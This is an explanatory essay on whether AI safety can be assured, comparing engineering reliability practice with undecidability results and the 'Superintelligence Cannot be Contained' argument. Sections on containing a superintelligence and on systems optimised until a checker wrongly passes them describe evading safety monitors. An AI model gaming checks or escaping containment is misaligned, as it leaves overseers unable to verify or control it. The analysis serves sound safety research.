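# Impossibility of certainty and impossibility of adequate confidence in AI safety

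## What assurance means, and how bridges and reactors get it without proof

In AI safety, an impossibility argument is an argument that nobody can show an advanced AI system to be safe. Such arguments draw on mathematical logic, the statistics of testing and the difficulty of judging a system that outperforms its judges. Some lead to the conclusion that certainty is impossible, because no proof can rule out every harmful failure. Others lead to the stronger conclusion that even well-founded confidence is impossible, so nobody could justifiably put the risk below one in a thousand or any other figure a regulator might ask for.

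A lack of certainty about its safety would not make AI unusual. Engineers have never proved that a bridge will stand for fifty years or that an airliner will not crash, yet people use both. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, accept that infallible knowledge about the safety of an AI system is unattainable. But they hold that people can still know a system is acceptably safe, in the everyday sense of "know", in which a well-supported belief may turn out false. A lack of adequate confidence would be far more serious, because engineers do have adequate confidence in bridges, reactors and airliners.

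### The vocabulary of assurance

ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the second edition of the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance is therefore always about some claim, and calling a system "assured" is incomplete without naming that claim. The definition also requires grounds, so an engineer's feeling of confidence is not assurance.

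In the standard's sense, a claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on some property of the system, for a stated period and under stated conditions. An example is "For the next ten years, on dry track, the brakes will stop a fully loaded train within 900 metres, with at most one failure in ten thousand stops." "The brakes are good" does not qualify because it states no limits, period or conditions.

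An assurance case is the auditable document that argues for a claim from evidence. ISO asks that its argument be sound, and defines a sound argument in the logician's way, as one whose conclusion follows from its premises and whose premises are all true. Read strictly, this is an awkward thing to ask for, since no assessor can be certain that every premise is true. The computer scientist Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, meets the difficulty directly: truth is "an ideal known only to the omniscient", and the nearest that people can come to it is confidence resting on reasons. An assessor who accepts an assurance case judges it to be sound and may be wrong. (Doubt about the argument itself is a large subject of its own.)

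A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), writing about the most capable general-purpose models in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts: the objectives the system has to meet, the argument that it meets them, the evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the case applies. They insist that a safety case is about outcomes, so passed tests are not enough without an explanation of why passing them makes serious harm unlikely enough. The developer bears the burden of argument because the reviewer starts by presuming that the system is unsafe.

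A guarantee is a stronger thing. It is a claim that holds in every case its terms cover, with no probability of failure left over. Mathematics supplies guarantees, including guarantees about software: a programmer can prove that a sorting routine returns a correctly ordered list for every possible input. But such a theorem covers less than safety. Rushby divides the assurance of a system into four claims:

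- the requirements satisfy the customer's intent;
- the assumptions correctly describe the world;
- the specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions;
- the implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

When the implementation is software, the claims about specification and implementation each relate one document to another, so formal proof can establish them. The claims about intent and about the world relate a document to something outside any document, so they can't be proved this way. Even software with a complete formal proof depends on fallible human judgement that the assumptions hold and that the formal text means what its readers think it means.

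A risk bound is a stated upper limit on the probability or rate of a harmful failure, such as one in ten thousand per year. Confidence is the justified degree of belief that a claim, such as a risk bound, is true. Adequate confidence is high enough confidence in a low enough risk bound for the decision at stake. How much is enough depends partly on values, and ISO defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Kaas and Habli give the example of an elevator. An engineer may report that its steel cables are a hundred times stronger than any load they will carry, and somebody else may answer that the factor should be a thousand. Measuring the cables can check the engineer's claim, but it can't settle how strong they should be.

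### A claim and the confidence in it

Suppose the maker of an emergency shutdown system claims that its probability of failing in a given year is below one in ten thousand. An assessor reviews the evidence and is 95% confident that the claim is true. The one in ten thousand describes the system, while the 95% describes the strength of the assessor's grounds for believing the claim. More evidence can raise the 95% without any change to the system, and ISO observes that gathering it can be worthwhile even when the estimate of the property being assessed stays the same.

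People who run the two figures together go wrong in both directions. A confidence of 95% does not mean a 5% chance of failure. Nor does it entitle anyone to treat the risk as one in ten thousand, because in the remaining 5% the bound is false and the true risk could be anything higher. How much this matters depends on how bad things are when the bound is false. If the true risk would then be one in a thousand, the overall probability of failure is at most

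0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000145,

which is about one and a half in ten thousand and not far from the stated bound. If a system that breaks the bound is certain to fail, the sum becomes

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05,

or one in twenty, some five hundred times the stated bound. In that situation a tighter bound is almost worthless. Cutting it from one in ten thousand to one in a million leaves the total at one in twenty, and only greater confidence brings it down.

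Buhl and colleagues use both layers in their sketch of an AI safety case. In their illustrative objective, a system poses unacceptable risk if its probability of causing an event with at least a thousand deaths is one in ten million per year or higher. The developer separately states how confident it is that each claim in the argument is true. Nobody has yet supported this kind of risk bound for a frontier model.

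### Bridges

European engineers design bridges to the Eurocodes, a family of common standards for structures. The codes express safety as a reliability index, written β, which de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023), in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*, relate to the probability of failure P by

P = Φ(−β),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. In the simplest case β counts the standard deviations between the expected margin of strength over load and zero, the point at which the structure gives way. For structures whose failure would have middling consequences the codes recommend a β of at least 3.8 over fifty years. For the highest class they recommend 4.3. CEN's *Eurocode* (2020), a draft of the next edition that the European standards committee circulated for comment, translates these into failure probabilities of about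 one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand over the fifty years. Major bridges belong in the highest class, and de Vries and colleagues report that many countries make the requirement stricter still for such bridges by stretching the period to a hundred years.

Society holds some bridges to a lower standard. The Dutch public works directorate requires a β of 4.3 over a hundred years for new bridges, 3.3 over thirty years for bridges built before 2012, and only 2.5 over fifteen years for a limited number of structures on secondary roads. A β of 2.5 corresponds to a nominal failure probability of about one in 160. The authorities accept more risk for old bridges because strengthening one costs far more than specifying thicker beams in a new design.

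Few designers calculate a failure probability. Most use partial factors, which are fixed numbers that the design code prescribes. A designer takes a cautious value for the strength of the material, typically one that 95% of samples would exceed, and divides it by a factor. The designer then takes a cautious value for each load and multiplies it by a factor. For concrete in compression, *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists factors of 1.5 for the strength, 1.35 for the permanent load and 1.5 for the variable load. If the cautious value of each load is 100 units, a concrete column needs a cautiously estimated strength of at least 1.5 × (135 + 150), or about 428 units, to carry a total load of 200.

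Köhler and colleagues checked whether this recipe delivers the target, using 810 design equations that cover the main materials and loads. The weighted average β was 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48, depending on which of three permitted load formulas a country adopts, and all three are below the nominal 3.8. The spread matters more than the averages, because even under the formula with the best average, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from a failure probability of about one in 120 to about one in 300,000. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) reports averages that are generally above the target, but also finds a large scatter and some designs that fall short. The two analyses differ on whether the average bridge or building meets the target, and Köhler and colleagues warn that their own absolute values depend on the modelling assumptions.

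The Eurocode targets also leave out human error, which is a large exclusion. CEN says the calculated probabilities therefore do not correspond directly to the rates at which structures actually fail. JCSS's *Target Reliability*, part of a model code from an international committee on structural safety, treats its targets as formal requirements that hold only on the assumption of good quality control, and excludes failures from "human error or ignorance". The failure probability calculated for a bridge is therefore the risk that remains if everybody did the job properly.

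Engineers trust it partly because they tuned it to experience. CEN allows code writers to calculate the reliability of an existing set of comparable structures that they consider satisfactory, and to adopt the result as the target. Köhler and colleagues also appeal to experience, noting that in about twenty years of use nobody has reported higher failure rates as a result of the Eurocode formulas.

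### Reactors

The usual safety measure for a nuclear reactor is core damage frequency, the estimated rate of accidents that severely overheat the fuel. Analysts estimate it by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators along every chain of events they can identify. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in ten thousand per reactor per year. The figure for a mid-class structure such as a bridge is similar, but it covers fifty years. Over the same fifty years, a reactor at the benchmark would have about one chance in two hundred of damaging its core. Core damage does not necessarily harm the public, because the containment building still separates the fuel from the outside, and regulators set separate, stricter targets for large releases of radiation.

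US nuclear law does not require proof that a plant is safe. Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which covers quality assurance for nuclear plants, defines it as the planned and systematic actions needed to provide "adequate confidence" that a structure, system or component will perform satisfactorily in service. In *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976), opponents of a reactor in Virginia went to court over a geological fault at the site. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the "reasonable assurance" required for a licence does not mean a site free of all risk. Neither the regulation nor the ruling states the required confidence as a percentage.

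Rushby gives a formula that connects the confidence and the failure rate. Let *q* be the assessor's confidence that a system contains no faults at all, and let *f* be the probability that a faulty system fails on a given demand, for instance when a reactor needs to shut down. A system without faults cannot fail in this sense, so the overall probability of failure on a demand is

*f* × (1 − *q*).

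In Rushby's reconstruction, early nuclear regulators gave no credit for careful design. They in effect set *q* to zero and relied on extensive random testing of the protection system to show that *f* was below one in a thousand. If they had accepted with 90% confidence that the system was free of faults, they could have reached the same result with much less testing, by showing only that *f* was below one in a hundred. Evidence about how a system was built and evidence about how it behaves can therefore partly substitute for each other.

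### Airliners

The legal requirement for airliners is written in words rather than as a number. In *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines a failure condition as extremely improbable if nobody expects it to occur "during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type". Catastrophic failure conditions, those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be extremely improbable, and no single failure may cause one. The well-known figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from the regulator's guidance. The edition that Rushby quotes offers such numbers as "aids to engineering judgment". The current edition, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), still describes its methods as a supplement to engineering and operational judgement, without the force of law.

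Rushby's formula shows why the one-in-a-billion figure cannot fully explain how aircraft are assured. Certification appears to presume that a faulty system will fail, which sets *f* to one. The result then depends entirely on *q*, and the assessor would need to be 99.9999999% confident that the system has no relevant fault. Rushby calls this "completely implausible" and finds no credible pair of values for *f* and *q* that would reach the figure.

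Airliners are nonetheless extremely safe, and Rushby offers an explanation in terms of the verbal requirement. The probability that a type of aircraft gets through *N* flights without a critical failure is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

However large *N* becomes, this probability never drops below *q*. An assessor who is 90% confident that the type has no critical fault can be at least 90% confident in a clean record over its whole life. That is a good start but not enough, because a regulator who certifies ten types at that level of confidence should expect one of them to have a critical fault. Any confidence that the faulty type will avoid accidents has to come from the second term, which shrinks as the number of flights grows.

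The solution is to predict the aircraft's life in stages. Rushby draws on a statistical result by Strigini and Povyakalo, which shows that even on the most pessimistic assumptions about *f*, the prediction stays well above the floor of *q* as long as the flights already completed without failure exceed about a tenth of the number the prediction covers. Flight tests supply perhaps a thousand flights, far too few to cover the life of a successful type, which may run to hundreds of millions. But they can be enough for the first six months of a small fleet. Those six months then supply the evidence for the next six with a larger fleet, and each later period is justified the same way. When operation reveals a fault, airlines report it, investigators look into it, and the regulator orders a repair or grounds the fleet, as the FAA did with the Boeing 787 in January 2013 over its batteries.

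Rushby uses this model to explain, in retrospect, why aircraft certification has succeeded. The practice worked before anyone had a statistical account of why. In the model, its success depends on a fleet that can start small, failures that people notice and report honestly, and enough time after the first failure to correct the rest of the fleet.

### What the confidence rests on

Engineers in all three industries work with physics they know well. They can assign probabilities to the strength of steel because mills produce it in large quantities and laboratories test it, and to the weight of traffic because sensors measure it. De Vries and colleagues, for example, use a load model calibrated with measurements from a Dutch motorway. According to CEN, any such probability model has to describe a well-defined population, and its results hold only for that population.

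Safety margins cover part of what the models miss. A cable with a hundredfold reserve of strength can hold even if engineers badly underestimate the load. Margins help most when failure is gradual, so JCSS asks for higher reliability from parts that would snap without warning than from parts that would sag first.

Engineers use failure records to correct both their models and their safety margins. The American rules for assessing the safety of aircraft systems, which date from 1970, allowed a manufacturer to certify an airplane with a hidden fault that could cause a catastrophe when combined with one further failure. After accidents and incidents exposed this gap, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) required manufacturers to limit the likelihood of such pairs of failures.

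Most new designs are also small changes to old ones, so the record is relevant to them. CEN builds this into its procedure. Ordinary structures use the partial factors, while new materials, or old ones outside their usual range, call for an explicit reliability analysis. When both the uncertainties and the consequences are outside common ranges, the draft points to a broader risk assessment and gives no further guidance. JCSS adds that when the consequences are extreme, a full analysis may lead to the conclusion that the structure should not be built. Established engineering can therefore already reject a project because of its risk, without demanding proof of safety.

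None of these supports requires certainty, and any of them can be weak or missing. According to ISO, people most need strong grounds before they depend on a system when it is complex, novel or built with technology that has a history of problems. ISO gives software as its example. Rushby adds that assurance requires both the system and its environment to be predictable, and that in some recent and forthcoming cases neither may be.

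### Five things "safety cannot be assured" may mean

Much confusion about AI comes from a single sentence doing several jobs. Write *R* for the true probability that a system causes the harm in question, *p* for a risk bound and *c* for a level of confidence. The evidence supports the bound if, given that evidence, an assessor is justified in believing "*R* is below *p*" to degree *c* or more. "The safety of AI cannot be assured" may then mean any of the following:

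1. No general procedure exists that gives the right verdict on every possible system.
2. Nobody can prove that this particular system is safe.
3. The evidence now available does not support this particular bound *p* at confidence *c*.
4. Evidence of a certain kind, such as test results, could never support it, in whatever quantity.
5. No evidence that anyone could obtain before the decision would ever support it.

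These differ greatly in strength. Even without a general procedure, it may be possible to reach correct verdicts on every system that anyone actually builds, just as a locksmith may open every lock in town without a method for all conceivable locks. Bridges are normally built without a proof that they are safe. A bound that the evidence doesn't support now may gain support when more evidence comes in or the designers change the system. A limit on one kind of evidence also doesn't limit the others. A thousand test flights provide little evidence about a hundred million, so certification also looks at how the manufacturer specified, built and checked the aircraft.

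The qualification about what anyone could obtain before the decision matters for the same reason. No one could collect evidence covering an airliner's whole service life before its first commercial flight. This would make assurance impossible if regulators had to approve the whole service life in one decision, but it does little harm because they can decide in stages.

Regulators sometimes approve equipment without a supported bound on its failure probability. The FAA accepts that it cannot determine failure probabilities for some cabin safety equipment, because evacuations vary in too many ways. It exempts that equipment from the probabilistic rule and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. This is a modest precedent, since the equipment limits the harm from an emergency that has already begun.

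Statements about AI often rank lower on this scale than they sound. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities, and they call for research into new techniques. The current lack of evidence and methods is a good reason not to deploy such a system today, but it leaves open whether researchers can develop them. Adequate confidence is permanently out of reach only if no obtainable evidence would ever be enough to support a bound that the decision really requires.

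### Restating an argument in terms of risk

We can test an impossibility argument by replacing every "proved safe" with "shown to have a risk below *p*, with confidence *c*" and checking whether each step still follows.

The values of *p* and *c* have to come from the decision at stake, or the test becomes too easy to pass. For harm on the scale that Buhl and colleagues consider, *p* might be one in ten million per year. If a system that exceeds this bound could be close to certain to cause the disaster, 95% confidence is of little use, as the shutdown system showed. The assessor would instead need a confidence level with implausibly many nines, the same problem Rushby found in aviation. An argument that fails as a point about proof can therefore still raise a serious objection about confidence.

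Engineers can show, with adequate confidence, that the probability of an ordinary bridge collapsing is below one in a hundred thousand over fifty years. They cannot prove that it will never collapse, but this would be a reason to keep the bridge closed only if opening it required proof. If the requirement is adequate confidence in that low probability, the premise that nobody can meet it is false, and the argument against opening the bridge fails. The step from "infallible knowledge is unattainable" to "nobody should deploy the system" fails for the same reason. Kaas and Habli defend the premise that infallible knowledge is unattainable, but they do not take that step.

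Now suppose that every document about the bridge comes from a contractor who wants it open and can forge any inspection report undetectably, and that nobody else can get near the structure. An inspector would read the same pages whether or not the steel was sound. The reports therefore cannot prove the bridge safe, and they cannot support a bound of one in a hundred thousand, or even one in a hundred, on its chance of failure. Asking for adequate confidence instead of proof doesn't help here, because the inspector can get either only from some other source of evidence.

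## Undecidability: no checker is right about every program

A checker is a procedure that reads a program and reports whether it is safe. It is a theorem of computer science that no checker gives the right verdict on every possible program. This is one possible meaning of "safety cannot be assured", and many arguments that nobody can ever prove advanced AI safe begin from it.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

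Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen, given a program's text and its input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program and input.

The proof starts by supposing that such a procedure, H, exists. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program as its input. D uses H to check whether that program would halt if given its own text. D then does the opposite, looping for ever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it therefore loops if H answers that D will halt, and halts if H answers that D will loop. H is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists.

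Half of the task is still easy, because anyone who runs a program that halts will eventually see it halt. But waiting never shows that a program will run forever, and by Turing's theorem no other method can show this for every program that does.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it sometimes prints the word *yes*. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as being shorter than a thousand lines, which a checker can test by counting. "Never causes harm" is a property of behaviour, so the theorem applies to it once someone defines harm exactly.

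### A program that is safe only if a puzzle has no solution

A simple two-step program shows directly why safety is undecidable:

1. Search for a solution to a certain puzzle, and stop searching when one turns up.
2. Do something harmful.

The program reaches the harmful step only if the search ends, so it is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The puzzle can be whether some other program halts, and the search is then running that program and waiting for it to halt. A checker that judged all these two-step programs correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

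*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The program goes through these numbers in order and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not such a sum, so it is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes any test that stops earlier. A checker can't certify it without a proof of the conjecture, and that proof wouldn't certify programs built around other unsolved problems.

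### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the best-known application to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They ask whether people could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human, by blocking it whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. This would require a function Harm(R, D) that reports whether running program R on input D, the state of the world, harms humans. They use the two-step program to prove that no such function works for every R and D.

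They extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the system can simulate every possible program and that its programming language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The theorem about Harm is correct, but assuming that a machine can run any program, as Alfonseca and colleagues do, doesn't make that particular machine's safety undecidable. A machine can simulate every possible program and still be harmless if the simulated programs have no access to the harmful operation. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this themselves when they treat the puzzle-solving step as harmless because it is isolated from the outside world.

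The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made a broader objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Engineers want to know about a particular program, and CSER argues that this may be possible even though no checker is right about every program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Designers could also build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, because people don't need it to solve arbitrary problems. CSER adds that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice, which it regards as a real source of risk.

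An example from Alfonseca and colleagues now illustrates the objection. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that moves between a fixed number of internal states as it reads and writes symbols on a tape. A busy beaver is the machine with a given number of states that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it halts. The best five-state machine known writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about forty other five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a computer-checked proof that showed whether each five-state machine halts when started on a blank tape. No procedure can do this for every number of states, and Alfonseca and colleagues explain that the method has to grow more complex without limit as the number of states increases.

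Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that, for practical purposes, the best case is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. If assessors could make the error rate arbitrarily small, they could meet any risk bound above zero. The theorem doesn't show that they can, however, and Alfonseca and colleagues don't specify the set of machines over which they would measure the rate. They note that people trust their phones without any formal guarantee, but they doubt that this trust would carry over to a superintelligence.

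### Five mechanisms of impossibility

The containment theorem is one of several dozen results that Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort by mechanism:

- **Deduction:** logic and computation cannot settle every question. Turing's and Rice's theorems belong here, as does the containment theorem.
- **Indistinguishability:** different systems can produce the same observations, so no amount of data separates them.
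- **Induction:** many different models fit any finite body of experience.
- **Trade-offs:** some desirable properties cannot all hold together, as Kenneth Arrow proved for voting systems.
- **Intractability:** an answer exists, but finding it takes more time or memory than anybody has.

Brcic and Yampolskiy call the deductive results the most damning for AI safety, but conclude that these results rule out only "100%-guarantees" and that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". Yampolskiy had reached a similar position in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). He argued that every verifier needs another verifier to check it, so people never get complete certainty of correctness, only a rising probability.

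The claim about deduction is well supported, but the claim that probabilistic guarantees are attainable has much less support, because Brcic and Yampolskiy offer no method for obtaining one for an advanced system. Two of the mechanisms they describe, indistinguishability and induction, are obstacles to probabilistic guarantees too. They also ask how high a probability would be enough, but don't answer.

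*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) appears to strengthen the deductive results. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an interaction with an AI system (the input, the output and the policy the output must obey) as a string *x*. The theorem is that beyond some threshold *n*, a fixed verifier cannot prove the combined statement "*x* complies with the policy and the complexity of *x* exceeds *n*". Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions of high complexity.

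That inference fails because the obstacle may lie entirely in the clause about complexity. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove that any string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold. Suppose the policy is "never command a speed above 50 km/h". A checker can read the commanded speed and certify every compliant interaction, however complex the camera image in the input.

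### What finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle's own theorems are more precise about what a checker can and cannot do. In the setting they describe, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code alone whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves the following for three simple rules:

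| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

If a program performs the forbidden action, the number of steps it took to do so is a certificate, since anyone can run the program for that many steps and check. No certificate system covers every program that never performs the action, because such a system would have to cover every two-step program whose puzzle has no solution.

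To check the rule about secrets, the gatekeeper has to compare what the program publishes under two different values of the secret. Outputs that agree so far may differ later, and if one run falls behind the other, the gatekeeper can't always tell whether that run has stopped or is just slow. The gatekeeper also can't confirm from what a program has done so far whether it follows or breaks the rule about requests, because a program that has answered a thousand requests may ignore the next, and one that hasn't answered yet may still do so.

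More generally, certificates can cover every program in a category only if a finite record of visible behaviour is enough to place a program there and nothing the program does later can remove it. This is useful to people who write rules, because a finite record can show that a program "publishes a signed statement before acting", but it can't show that a program will "never" do something or will "always eventually" do it.

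A rulebook that certifies only safe programs will always miss some safe ones, however many rules are added. For any such rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, so the rulebook cannot contain one. The search never ends and the program never performs the forbidden action, so it is safe, but the rulebook cannot certify it. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

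### Time limits and systems that always halt

A time limit makes the safety question decidable. If a program must not perform the forbidden action within its first *T* steps, a checker can run it for *T* steps and see whether it does. The Ethereum blockchain, for example, caps the computation of every transaction.

The checker cannot always get the answer faster by reading the code. Consider a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, then performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe" and stays idle if it is "unsafe". The verdict is wrong whenever it arrives early enough for the program to act on it within the time limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must therefore take essentially the whole time limit on some programs. A faster checker must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

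Real computers have finite memory, which makes checking their programs possible in principle, but the check can also take too long. A program with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible configurations, so if it has not acted within 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a configuration and will never act. With only 100 bits, this is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take about forty trillion years at a billion steps per second.

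Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building limits into AI from the start. They define the intended behaviour with a judge function, which returns true if an output is acceptable for a given input. Rice's theorem implies that no checker can tell, for every possible AI system, whether all its outputs satisfy the judge. But many neural networks perform a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations on each input, so they always halt. If the input also has a fixed length of *L* bits, a checker can in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs.

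This is decidable but hopeless in practice, because a text of a hundred eight-bit characters has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected one with a harmless default, so the combined system satisfies the judge on every input. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they identify writing the judge as the main practical difficulty.

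An agent runs a model repeatedly and feeds its outputs back into it, so the agent may not be guaranteed to halt even if each run of the model does. Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee with a global step counter, or with a design that forces the system into a final state after a limited time. They say that halting makes alignment something a computer could check, but does not make the system aligned.

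Even that needs a limit on the inputs as well as on the running time, because guaranteed halting is not enough when inputs can be arbitrarily long. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample, a program that takes a number *n*, runs a second program for *n* steps, and outputs 1 if the second program has halted by then and 0 if it has not. The first program always halts, but a checker that could determine whether it outputs 0 for every *n* could also determine whether the second program ever halts.

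Undecidability does not apply to an AI system with a maximum input length and a cap on its steps, because a checker could in principle try every case. But there are far too many cases for any computer to check, so in Brcic and Yampolskiy's terms the obstacle is intractability rather than deduction.

### Approving only some of the safe programs

A gatekeeper can meet its obligations without judging every program correctly. Pérez-Acle proves that a checkable set is enough if it contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and no unsafe ones. The set may leave out other safe programs. Linux already works this way for extensions to its core. A verifier admits only the extensions it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

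Rejecting safe systems along with unsafe ones makes a checker less useful. Pérez-Acle measured this loss on small artificial systems, using a crude rule that admits only systems without the forbidden action anywhere in them. The rule never admitted an unsafe system, but it admitted 71.9% of the safe systems with three internal states and only 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated rule could do better, since exact classification is possible for systems this small.

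An important question for AI is whether a checkable set of programs can include systems that people want to use. Alfonseca and colleagues think it cannot, because a system capable of helping with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs an unrestricted programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, while formal verification works only for highly restricted programs. The language requirement is the weakest part of this argument, because people can write easily checked programs in an unrestricted language. The requirements for sensors and the state of the world are harder to dismiss, because a proof about the program has to rest on assumptions about everything the program will encounter.

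### How often the obstacle appears

Undecidability is a worst-case result. It shows that every checker fails on some program, but not how often. Pérez-Acle studied how often failures occur using 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if the forbidden action had not occurred.

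With 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30.2% of those of length 24. The highest miss rate for any length was 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. With 64 steps the test missed two programs in total, and with 128 or more it missed none. These figures exclude programs that Pérez-Acle's methods could not classify as safe or unsafe, which might include some that break the rule very late.

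Longer testing helped less with the rule about secrets. The test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on the length of the program, no matter how long the runs were. Pérez-Acle traced the errors to programs that publish the same endless sequence at different speeds for the two values of the secret, so the two outputs never match when the test stops.

Programs designed to defeat a checker gave a very different result. Pérez-Acle took eight checkers and generated a program for each that runs the checker on the program's own text, then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. With time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, the checker that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that scanned its code for the forbidden instruction.

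Work on the halting problem shows that how often a checker succeeds depends strongly on what counts as a typical program. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that for one standard kind of Turing machine, a fast procedure correctly decides whether a program halts for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the number of states grows. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the procedure relies on most random programs crashing almost at once. The tape of these machines has an end on one side, and *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) explains that most random programs run off that end before returning to any earlier state.

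*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) introduces the term "almost decidable" for problems whose undecidable part makes up a vanishing share of cases. It proves that the halting problem is almost decidable in some general-purpose programming languages but not in others.

Suppose a programming language lets a program end with any amount of text that is never run. A program can then run the checker on its own full text and do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the working part of this program takes *c* bits, versions with added text make up one in 2ᶜ of all programs of each greater length, and the checker is wrong about every one of them. This share may be tiny, but it doesn't shrink as programs get longer, so the checker's success rate cannot approach 100%. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) derives limits of this kind from Kolmogorov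 complexity.

### From proof to probability

To restate the argument in terms of risk, we have to say where the probability comes from, since the theorems themselves contain none.

Suppose a checker flips coins and, for every program, gives the right verdict with a probability of at least two thirds. An ordinary procedure without coins could then work through all possible sequences of flips, for longer and longer runs, and add up the probability of each verdict. The total for the right verdict would eventually pass one half, while the total for the wrong one could never exceed one third. The procedure would thus decide the safety of every program, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle concludes that randomising the checker in this way does not help. The same reasoning rules out any fixed success rate above one half, so this version of the argument also covers checkers that are only probably right.

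An assessor usually asks how likely this particular system is to be harmful, given what people know about it and how it came about. That probability is taken over the programs the system might be, and the checker can be wrong about some of them. Pérez-Acle notes that the theorem on randomised checkers does not concern this kind of accuracy.

The random programs show that a low risk bound is sometimes available. If more than about two in a million such programs were unsafe and still passed the 128-step test, a sample of this size would very probably have contained at least one. The bound covers only programs drawn in the same way, and only those whose status Pérez-Acle could settle. But it is available even though no checker is right about every program in that language, so the absence of a perfect checker does not by itself prevent well-founded confidence. Similarly, for a single program,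 a mathematician can have good reasons to believe Goldbach's conjecture, and so to believe that the Goldbach program is safe, without a proof of either.

The low error rates for random programs do not carry over to trained AI systems, however, because those systems are not random programs. CSER observes that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle, but optimisation can make a system hard to check without anybody intending it. If developers keep adjusting a system until a checker approves it, they may end up with a safe version or with an unsafe one that the checker wrongly approves.

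Suppose that a checker passes every safe version and one in a thousand unsafe versions. If half of the submitted versions are safe, about one in a thousand of those that pass is unsafe. If only one submitted version in a thousand is safe, about half of those that pass are unsafe, even though the checker's error rates are the same. Optimisation can also raise the share of unsafe versions that the checker passes.

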